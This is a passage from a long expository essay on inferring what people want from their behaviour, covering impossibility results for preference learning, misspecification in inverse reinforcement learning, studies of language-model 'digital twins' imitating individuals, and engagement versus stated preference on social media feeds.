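| Zero | Anything | 0 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.70 |
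| *R*_π | Doughnuts on 70% of days | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| −*R*_π | Doughnuts on 30% of days | 0.21 | 0.49 |

If temptation explains her lunches, the assistant does better by assuming she always fails to get what she wants than by assuming she always succeeds. But it could pick the better assumption only by luck, because it cannot tell from her behaviour which one to make.

A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 shows how costly this ignorance can be. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible:

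max over *R* of regret(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of regret(π′, *R*).

Suppose each lunch can be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2 per lunch. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, the observer can't rule out the one under which the assistant does badly. An assistant that always orders salad could therefore lose 2 on every lunch. An assistant that tosses a coin every day can't lose more than 1 per lunch on average, and no policy has a better guarantee.

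Everitt and colleagues had in mind a robot that receives a corrupted reward signal. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that the theorem carries over with little extra work, and saw the results about simplicity as the main new contribution.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The pigeon theory seems to deserve rejection on those grounds. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They then show that the three odd pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

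1. Take the shortest program that specifies any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into one of the three pairs, for example by defining a planner that always returns it.

The resulting program is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest possible one, where *c* is the length of the added lines and doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. If the shortest explanation of someone's behaviour took a billion bits and the added lines took a few hundred, the difference would be negligible.

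Reversing an explanation costs even less. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Even if an observer finds the right explanation, putting a minus sign on both the wants and the planner gives an opposite explanation that fits the behaviour equally well. Suppose the woman wants the salad and gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand. Under the reversed explanation, she wants to avoid the salad, but her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, also with too much weight on whatever is close. An assistant that acted on this explanation would try to get her the lunches she likes least.

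### What the proof leaves open

This shows that the odd pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible explanation, the one most people would accept, is longer. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to start from their actual wants and biases. A strict search for the shortest program would then find the sensible explanation, because the added lines in the odd pairs would make them slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is unlikely and give three informal arguments.

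A sensible explanation of human behaviour has to contain a great deal of detail. For example, it must specify how strongly random digits affect the price each person offers for each product, not just that they have an effect. The explanation is therefore complicated, but so is the behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour may be just as long.

They also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If behaviour doesn't settle such disagreements, an explanation that assumes one answer is rational contains information that the behaviour lacks. This is a better argument, but extra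 information doesn't always require a longer program. A recipe contains information that the finished cake doesn't, and may still be shorter than a full description of the cake.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, without finding one. That is some evidence that no such rule exists, though simple rules can be hard to find.

The conjecture is plausible but unproved. The reviewer who credited Everitt and colleagues with the regret theorem also criticised Armstrong and Mindermann for assuming without justification, in an early draft, that the sensible explanation is complex, and asked for more rigorous support. The reviewer found their reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

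The result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on the conjecture. A standard simplicity rule halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the rule favours the original by about 1,000 to 1. But this preference comes only from the language the programs are written in. In a language that uses penalties to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, the original might need the minus signs instead.

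### Choosing another language

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so one could choose a language that favours the sensible explanation. The single symbol 0 could stand for that explanation, while every rival would need a long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and their theorem applies to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as negating a function or finding the largest number in a list take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, which leaves a gap in the argument.

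Designing a language in which the sensible explanation is short doesn't help someone who is trying to avoid assumptions, because the designer must already know that explanation.

### Adding a few obvious assumptions

The natural response is to add assumptions that nobody would dispute. Examples in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) include "people are at least weakly rational" and a labelled case in which an irrelevant number sways someone's judgement.

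One reader of an earlier post by Armstrong commented that he had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning, although he could have stabbed himself. He thought this was enough to reject the idea that he wants nothing or always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong replied that such facts rule out a few explanations and leave a vast number of others, so anyone who adds enough facts ends up writing out the person's preferences by hand. The reader answered that a much smaller share of the remaining explanations must be harmful, which might be good enough, but neither of them offered a way to measure that share.

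In the lunch example, the sandwich test can't distinguish a woman who likes doughnuts from one who gives in to temptation, because both would rather not be stabbed. Weak assumptions rule out absurd explanations, but taste, temptation, misjudgement and ignorance, the explanations in dispute, all remain possible.

Another reader suggested looking for sequences of trades that leave a person with less than they started with. This would often expose real errors, but it assumes that people don't enjoy trading for its own sake.

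### Looking inside the head

Armstrong argues that even a brain scan may not reveal what someone wants. He imagines a simple machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses a second button until somebody flips the switch again. We know its entire program, but that program is consistent with three accounts of what the machine wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts like coercive brain surgery. Or it may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

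The example is a little unfair, because brains contain far more structure than this machine. A scan could show that the woman's brain doesn't simply look up each lunch in a list. If we also require the planner and the reward function to match separate parts of her brain, we can reject many pairs. But her craving for the doughnut and her plan to eat well are both in her brain and both affect what she buys, so someone still has to decide which of them counts as what she wants. Armstrong adds that the brain often uses the same machinery for different purposes. The moral preference for purity, for instance, draws on the emotion of disgust, so wants and biases may not have separate locations.

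The woman's stated reasons raise the same problem, since her morning remark about salad may be just more behaviour to explain. Armstrong points out that an observer who knew nothing about people could assume they are always rational and that their words are "speech acts", said for effect like a dishonest politician's.

One reader of his essay proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's wants should be the same in both cases, so any difference probably comes from a bias that affects one more than the other. For example, people tend to discount the future less in what they say than in what they do. The comparison can show that a bias exists, but not whether it is mainly in what people do or in what they approve of. The woman may be giving in to temptation at noon, or trying to sound sensible at breakfast. The reader accepted that the method would still need some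 labelled examples, though perhaps far fewer.

### How people manage it

People constantly infer each other's wants from behaviour, and they are often right. If someone turns red, shouts and throws a punch, nearly everyone concludes that he is angry. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, but *Is my result wrong* argues that people already share the necessary assumptions, because evolution gave them similar "empathy modules". They use these to understand themselves and others, so their conclusions usually agree.

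On this account, both sides are right. Nobody can infer wants from behaviour without assumptions, but people have those assumptions built in and rarely notice using them, so the inference feels simple. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this to explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry, which comes naturally to people but would be far harder to program than the laws of electromagnetism.

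Programmers also build the assumptions into software without writing them down. Suppose a team builds a detector for clickbait, articles that people click on but don't really want to read. The programmers choose the examples and adjust the detector until its results look right to them. In doing so they supply their own judgements about what readers want, though they may think of it as debugging. This works well as long as other people share those judgements and the new articles resemble the old ones. *Is my result wrong* warns that the detector will probably generalise poorly beyond those conditions, because human empathy works only in familiar kinds of situation. The worry is reasonable, but the essay offers no experiment to support it.

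### What language models may have learned

If people share these assumptions, a program might learn them from what people write. Armstrong considered this possibility in 2020, before the first popular chatbots. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough to teach a program roughly what a want is. The program can then interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction, which contain a vast amount of information about wants and mistakes.

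In his pessimistic scenario, wants and mistakes are too entangled for a program to separate them using a few examples. Being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste, because in both cases some feature of the situation changes how much a person will pay. Other mistakes, such as racial bias and hindsight bias, have little in common with this one or with each other. The program might learn categories that match the examples and then go wrong on new cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on mostly wrong labels.

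Today's language models make the optimistic scenario more plausible. Given a description of the woman's lunches, a chatbot can suggest temptation as the explanation without special training, because people have written so much about it. In practice, a developer who needs common-sense judgements about ordinary cases may no longer have to write the assumptions by hand.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Text is also behaviour, and a model trained on it learns what people say about wants and mistakes. The developer makes a normative assumption by treating those statements as correct. That assumption is sensible when nearly everyone agrees, as with the angry man. When people disagree, the model can reproduce several opinions, but someone still has to choose between them. We also can't tell from a model's fluency about familiar cases whether it has learned the categories people use or others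 that have matched them so far.

### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Suppose a designer accepts all this and assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. The assumption won't be exactly true, but the designer can hope that a small error in the behavioural model will lead to only a small error in the inferred wants.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this hope is justified. Let *g* be the person's real planner, *f* the planner the designer assumes, and *R*\* the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the method finds a reward function *R*′ such that

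*f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*\*).

If *f* and *g* differ, *R*′ may differ from *R*\*. Skalse and Abate used two tests of whether the difference between *R*′ and *R*\* matters. The lenient test requires *R*′ to have the same best policies as *R*\*, and the strict test requires *R*′ to rank all policies in the same order as *R*\*.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates under the lenient test | Errors it tolerates under the strict test |
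|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong rationality parameter *b* |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Boltzmann rationality passes the lenient test under a wide range of errors, which helps explain its popularity. But it fails when the error is temptation, because a person who usually gives in takes a worse action more often than the best one.

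The strict test is much harder to pass. Suppose another customer buys doughnuts on 60% of days, soup on 30% and salad on 10%. She likes doughnuts best and salad second, but often orders soup out of habit. The method correctly infers that doughnuts are her favourite, but ranks soup above salad. An assistant that relied on this ranking would order her soup whenever the doughnuts ran out. By contrast, a wrong value of *b* is harmless because it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

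These results assume that the designer knows the person's discount factor and where each action leads. If the designer is wrong about either, none of the standard models is certain to pass even the lenient test. Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they set out to measure how large the errors can be.

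Their measure of the distance between two reward functions removes everything that makes no difference to how each function ranks policies, scales what is left to a standard size, and then compares the results. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, and 1 means they are exactly opposite. Simply subtracting one function from the other wouldn't work, because multiplying every reward by 100 produces very different numbers but the same ranking, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but have opposite effects.

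Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no standard model can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large. The same is true of any error in the probabilities of where actions lead. This is because two reward functions can produce identical behaviour under one discount factor and be exact opposites under another that is almost the same. A method that uses this behaviour can infer only one reward function, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

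In a milder example, a small error in the assumed discount factor leads to a much larger error in the inferred value. Suppose the woman enjoys a doughnut 3 more than a salad, but each salad brings a health benefit 100 days later. If *b* is 1 and she buys doughnuts on 70% of days, the benefit must be worth about 2.15 to her now. If her discount factor is 0.99 per day, the benefit is worth 5.9 when it arrives. An assistant that assumes 0.98 will infer 16.2. Suppose an exercise class offers the same benefit after only ten days. It is worth about 5.3 to her now, but the assistant values it at about 13, and will sign her up even if the time and discomfort reduce the class's value to her by 10.

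The road in Nottingham to which Google's method gave such a large reward was wrongly marked, which is a real example of an error about the world.

Small errors in the record of behaviour can have the same effect. If someone buys doughnuts on 50.1% of days and the record shows 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. Skalse and Abate note that their proof of this relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that such people are probably rare.

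These results describe the worst case over every possible reward function. If the designer can rule some out, the guarantees may improve. For instance, when only a single step in a task carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate's results therefore show that a nearly correct behavioural model doesn't guarantee nearly correct inferred wants, not that inference usually fails. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining them with other kinds of evidence, and using agents that act cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

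### Why prediction is unaffected

None of this matters to the café owner, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits the woman's policy predicts the same lunches. The greedy planner with *R*_π is behaviour cloning written as a reward function.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the point with a joke theory of physics, in which tiny invisible angels move every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so engineers could use either one to make predictions. Two theories of what a person wants may also predict the same behaviour, but lead to very different results when an AI system acts on them.

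A reader of the essay suggests that an assistant might infer that someone doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation, and so help them cut down. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, since those who try it seek more, and that everyone who avoids it is making a mistake. Both inferences fit what people do now, given a suitable account of human error.

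Mistakes in prediction are also easier to detect than mistakes about what someone wants. If the café owner's program wrongly predicts what customers will do when the menu changes, the owner will see unsold doughnuts, whereas an assistant may misjudge what the woman wants and never be able to tell from her behaviour.

### What would settle the dispute

Someone could refute the conjecture about simplicity by finding a short program that takes in a person's behaviour and separates wants from mistakes in a way most people would accept. Proving the conjecture would be harder, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity and nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

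Researchers could now test how many normative assumptions a program needs. They could give a language model a small set of cases that people have labelled as wants or mistakes, then ask it about different kinds of mistake, other cultures and situations that nobody has written about. Armstrong's optimistic scenario would look right if the model's judgements matched those of people who had thought carefully about the new cases, and the pessimistic scenario would look right if they matched only on cases like the labelled ones. In the discussion of *Is my result wrong*, a reader suggested turning the essay's claim about poor generalisation into a machine-learning experiment, and the author welcomed the idea.

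Such tests can only compare a program's judgements with people's. Suppose the woman chooses salad whenever she orders a day ahead, still does so after learning everything relevant about both lunches, and is glad afterwards. Most people would then agree that the doughnuts were a mistake. But someone who thinks her real wants are the ones she has in front of the shop window could accept all this evidence and still disagree, and observing more of her choices wouldn't prove them wrong.

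## How closely artificial agents reproduce real people

An agent that only has to predict people's choices doesn't need to know which ones are mistakes, but it has to make the same choices, including the mistakes. Centaur predicts the choices of people in psychology experiments well. It is harder to copy one person, including her answers to questions she hasn't been asked before. Several research groups have tested whether detailed data about a person make this possible.

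### Building a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one real person so that it answers as that person would. Many researchers use data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans for about two and a half hours each. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. They also included classic experiments on bias and offers of 40 products at various prices.

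To build a twin, a researcher turns one person's survey questions and answers into text, about 128,000 characters for the full survey. The researcher puts this text into a language model's prompt, along with a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The model's parameters don't change, so one model can simulate all 2,058 people. The researcher then compares each twin's answer with the real person's answer.

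### Accuracy and correlation

The usual measure of accuracy for one answer is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

Correlation measures something different: whether the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. Suppose four of the café's customers rate doughnuts from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 4, 5, 5 and 6. Three agents try to reproduce them:

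| Agent | Its answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the typical answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rates everyone one point too high | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Answers at random | Anything from 1 to 7 | 0.68 on average | 0 on average |

The agent with the best accuracy gives the same answer for every customer, so it can't tell them apart. Its correlation is undefined for the same reason, though researchers often count it as 0. Even random answers score 0.68 for accuracy, because most of them are within a few points of the right one. An accuracy figure therefore means little until we know what an agent with no information about the person would score.

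The typical answer might be enough for the café owner to decide how much to bake, but to send vouchers to the customers who like doughnuts most, the owner needs agents whose answers correlate with the customers' own.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test, from Columbia Business School, is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. The team ran 19 studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 survey and on their digital twins. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Many of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in the training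 data of GPT-4.1, the language model used.

The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and people who repeated an earlier set of tasks two weeks later matched their own answers with an accuracy of 0.817. The twins seem closer to human consistency than to guessing, but the personal data contributed very little. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 with no information about them. The difference between the full data and the demographic facts was not statistically significant.

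The correlation between twins and people averaged about 0.2. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins picked up some real differences between people, and the detailed data helped them do so. For one question, about feeling a lack of control, the correlation was 0.11 with demographics alone and 0.56 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, so a whole panel of twins estimates the human average about as accurately as a sample of ten people would.

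### Five distortions

The published version describes five ways in which the twins misrepresent people:

- **Too little individuality.** On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from their own humans' by 0.25 on average, but by only 0.18 from those of the same model with no personal data.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins were closer still, at 0.13, to versions that had only the demographic facts.
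- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins were more likely than their humans to think that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Excess rationality.** Twins knew facts that their humans didn't, and more often chose the answer that a careful reasoner would give.

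Of these, excess rationality is the most serious for imitation. For example, adding an unattractive third product to a menu often changes people's preference between the other two, but the twins did not show this effect. They also failed to reproduce people's tendency to stick with a default option in a newly designed study, but showed it strongly in a famous one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the famous study. If so, the twins were repeating a published finding about people in general, not reproducing any individual's tendency to keep the default.

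These twins gave more rational answers than the people they imitated, but they also replaced much of what was individual about each person with what the model predicts for people in general. Their answers therefore may not show what a person would want if she were informed and made no mistakes, which is what an assistant needs to know.

### Why other results look better

Toubia and colleagues reported that twins built from the same survey reached 88% of human consistency, which is the twins' accuracy (72%) divided by the accuracy of people who answer the same questions twice (82%). *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) originally reported 85% on the same measure for twins based on interviews. Random answers in the Columbia studies would score 77%.

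Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. In November 2026, the team revised the paper and reran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method picked exactly the answer the person had chosen on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

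| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but always giving the most common answer would score 75% on that scale. The twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and human consistency, which is a fairer measure. In the Columbia studies, personal data closed only about a sixth of the gap between a twin with no data and human consistency. This comparison is rough because the two teams scored answers differently and the Columbia consistency figure came from other tasks. Still, it suggests that Park and colleagues' twins were better at this task, not just measured more generously.

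The task may explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but participants had still stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and had said something from which it could be inferred for about four in ten. For example, if someone says she goes to church every week, it is easier to predict her answers to other questions about religion. Questions in the Columbia studies were more often about unfamiliar situations.

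Correlations can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues point out that the original interview study calculated them across questions for each person, while they calculated them across people for each question. A program can do well on the first calculation just by knowing which statements people tend to agree with more.

The richer data fixed some of the Columbia distortions. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the people they modeled 73% of the time and with a generic version of the model 64% of the time, which reverses the Columbia result. They also removed about half of the excess in seven of eight measured distortions, including the lack of variety.

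But the personal data did not help with choices about money. In games that test generosity, trust and cooperation, the twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own retest. The twins' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values translate into choices when money is at stake. This is another example of the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

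Three of the authors later founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

Kinzinger and Hartmann report higher figures from a German household survey not designed for building twins. They gave open models hundreds of each person's past answers and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.59, which is three times the Columbia correlation. The survey covers work, family and household equipment, so many of the answers the models had to predict may follow from the ones they were given. The models were more accurate with the raw answers than with a written portrait of the person.

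### Simulating a population

Many users of simulated people don't need to match individuals. A synthetic survey sample, for example, is a set of simulated respondents meant to reproduce how a population would answer. Errors about individuals may cancel out in such a sample, but errors that the respondents share remain.

The Pew Research Center tested synthetic samples against its own polls in September 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the synthetic samples tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. These faults resemble the stereotyping and lack of variety in the Columbia twins.

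*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports better results for a specially trained model. On questions withheld from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.6% for the very simple method of using the national figure, so the model improved on it by about one percentage point. On entirely new questions, Claude Opus 5 (3.7%) and Opus 5.5 (3.3%) did better than the specialised model (4.7%).

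Decision models, a new type of AI model, may be better than language models at reproducing the variety in people's choices. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For the woman's lunch, it could return 70% for the doughnut and 30% for the salad, whereas a language model might answer "doughnut" almost every time.

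Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten decision models with eight language models on a survey about household spending, a set of economic games, and a field experiment in which job applicants chose between two call-centre jobs. The four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers better than the language models did in all three settings. As the pay gap between the two jobs changed, people and the decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly.

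In the games, however, the language models were better at giving typical answers. Saxena and colleagues measured this by drawing one answer from a model and one from a person, and counting a win for the model if its answer was more common among people. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A wins 50% of the time, while a randomly drawn person wins against another 31% of the time. Several language models scored higher than people, which shows how little their answers varied.

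Decision models leave out some human error too. An estimated 25% to 30% of the job applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random, but nearly all the models did so less than 10% of the time. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the choices. Their study also compares whole distributions, which a model could match while assigning answers to the wrong people, so it can't show whether a model given one person's history would choose as that person does.

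### Replacing some of the participants

A researcher might accept imperfect twins if they reduced the number of people needed for a study. The safe way to use them is to ask some real people, measure how far their twins are off, and correct the answers of the other twins accordingly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examine how much this can save. With an unlimited supply of twins, the largest possible reduction in the variance of an estimated average is

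reduction in variance = (correlation between twins and people)².

A correlation of 0.2 reduces the number of participants a study needs by 4%, from 1,000 to 960. The German twins' correlation of 0.59 would reduce it by about a third. To make up for losing a tenth of the participants, the correlation must be above √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

For experiments, the correlation has to be calculated among people in the same condition, because a twin can reproduce the average effect without predicting who differs from the average. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. The median was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26, so the twins could not have replaced the last tenth of the participants in any of the experiments. One experiment tested a well-known bias by having people judge the same options described either as gains or as losses. The change in wording had an effect of 0.76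 standard deviations on people and 0.94 on twins, but the correlation within each condition was 0.003, so the twins did not predict which people were more prone to the bias.

### Results from newer models

Several of the discouraging results come from older models. Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments used answers from GPT-4.1-mini, and the main Columbia results came from a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.23 once they turned off the randomness in its answers. Using Centaur as the base model gave worse results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that most models stayed close to generic expectations about how people score. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.1.

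Tests with 2026 models show uneven progress. Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 are the strongest evidence that a recent model can use personal data, but those results also include the failure on economic games. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8 on a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The correlation rose from 0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.22 with GPT-5.4, but fell slightly from Qwen3.8's predecessor to Qwen3.8. The best possible saving was about 7%. Fuller descriptions of each person did not reliably improve the models' estimates of the gaps between the parties.

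General progress in AI may make imitation harder. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 study by Marcel Binz and others, which found that the training a language model receives after its initial training on text systematically makes it less like people. At this stage, developers usually reward correct and helpful answers, which people often don't give.

### Data, model or inconsistency

A twin may fail to reproduce a person's answers because the data contain too little about the person, because the model uses the data badly, or because the person would not give the same answer twice.

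People's inconsistency can't explain all of the shortfall. Suppose each answer combines a stable part with random noise, and people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of *R*. A twin that knew the stable part exactly would then have a correlation of √*R* with the answers on one occasion. If 0.2 were the highest correlation a twin could reach, *R* would be only 0.04, and people's answers would be almost unrelated to their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues found an *R* of 0.76 on the General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, which would allow a correlation of about 0.87. Nobody has published *R* for the 164 Columbia outcomes. Repeating those studies with the same people would show how much of the shortfall is due to noise.

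A twin can also predict a person's choices more accurately than a retest does, so human consistency is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. If the woman chooses her lunch independently each day, her choices on two days match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a program that always predicts a doughnut is right 70% of the time.

To test whether a shortfall comes from the personal data or the model, researchers can train a conventional statistical program on the same data and other people's answers to the target question. Peng and colleagues did this for 106 outcomes. The program's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins, which were given no one's answers to the target questions, did as well as a program trained on about 180 people. This suggests that most of the Columbia shortfall comes from the data, although a better program might extract more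 from the same answers.

In Park and colleagues' study, a smaller language model trained on other participants' answers matched 75.2% of survey answers, compared with 72.8% for the untrained twins. Better use of the data would therefore close about a third of the remaining gap to human consistency. In the economic games, training reduced the error from 0.29 to 0.24, but the model achieved this by predicting typical play for nearly everyone, without learning how individuals differ.

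A decisive study would ask the same people every target question at least twice and build their twins from several kinds of data, including interviews and records of past choices. It would then compare prompted models with models trained on other people's answers. If the trained models did much better with the same data, the prompted models would be using it poorly. If every model improved when given the records of past choices, the interviews and surveys would have left out something important. The economic games would be a good place to start, because people's own choices in them are fairly consistent and two hours of conversation did not help predict those choices.

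## Whether clicks, ratings and approval show what people want

Researchers can check a digital twin's answer against the real person's. Companies that run news feeds and chatbots have no such answer to check against when they try to give people what they want, so they rely on what people click, how long they stay and what they approve of. Clicks and time spent are revealed preferences. A thumbs-up is a kind of stated preference, though people give it quickly and often before they know how a chatbot's advice turned out.

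### Staying longer than one wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. In their model, the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

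Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. Each item also costs the user *w*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average,

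items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *w*) / (1 − *q*) − *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In both lines, the first term covers the items she wants to see and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. The table uses *v* = 2 and *w* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
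| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Longest sessions possible with this *q* | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As the platform raises *p* in the first four rows, sessions double in length and the user's own valuation falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, her reflective self stops opening the app, and the platform sees a user with long sessions suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that maximises time spent always leaves the user with no net value. She views ten items per session on both of the last two feeds, so the platform can't tell from session length which of them she values.

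Content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad for people. Suppose it is also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. With *q* at 0.8, the user's valuation rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0 when *p* is about 0.9. Time spent is therefore a good guide to the user's valuation until *p* reaches 0.5, but becomes a bad one as *p* rises further.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the normative assumption that the reflective self's valuation is the true one. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's enjoyment should count would calculate the losses differently.

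### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared the two kinds of preference on a real platform. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

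The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, in response to the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms favour algorithms that bring people back.

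People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement and stated preference therefore differed modestly, and mainly on political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about the same in both feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed with fewer views they disagree with.

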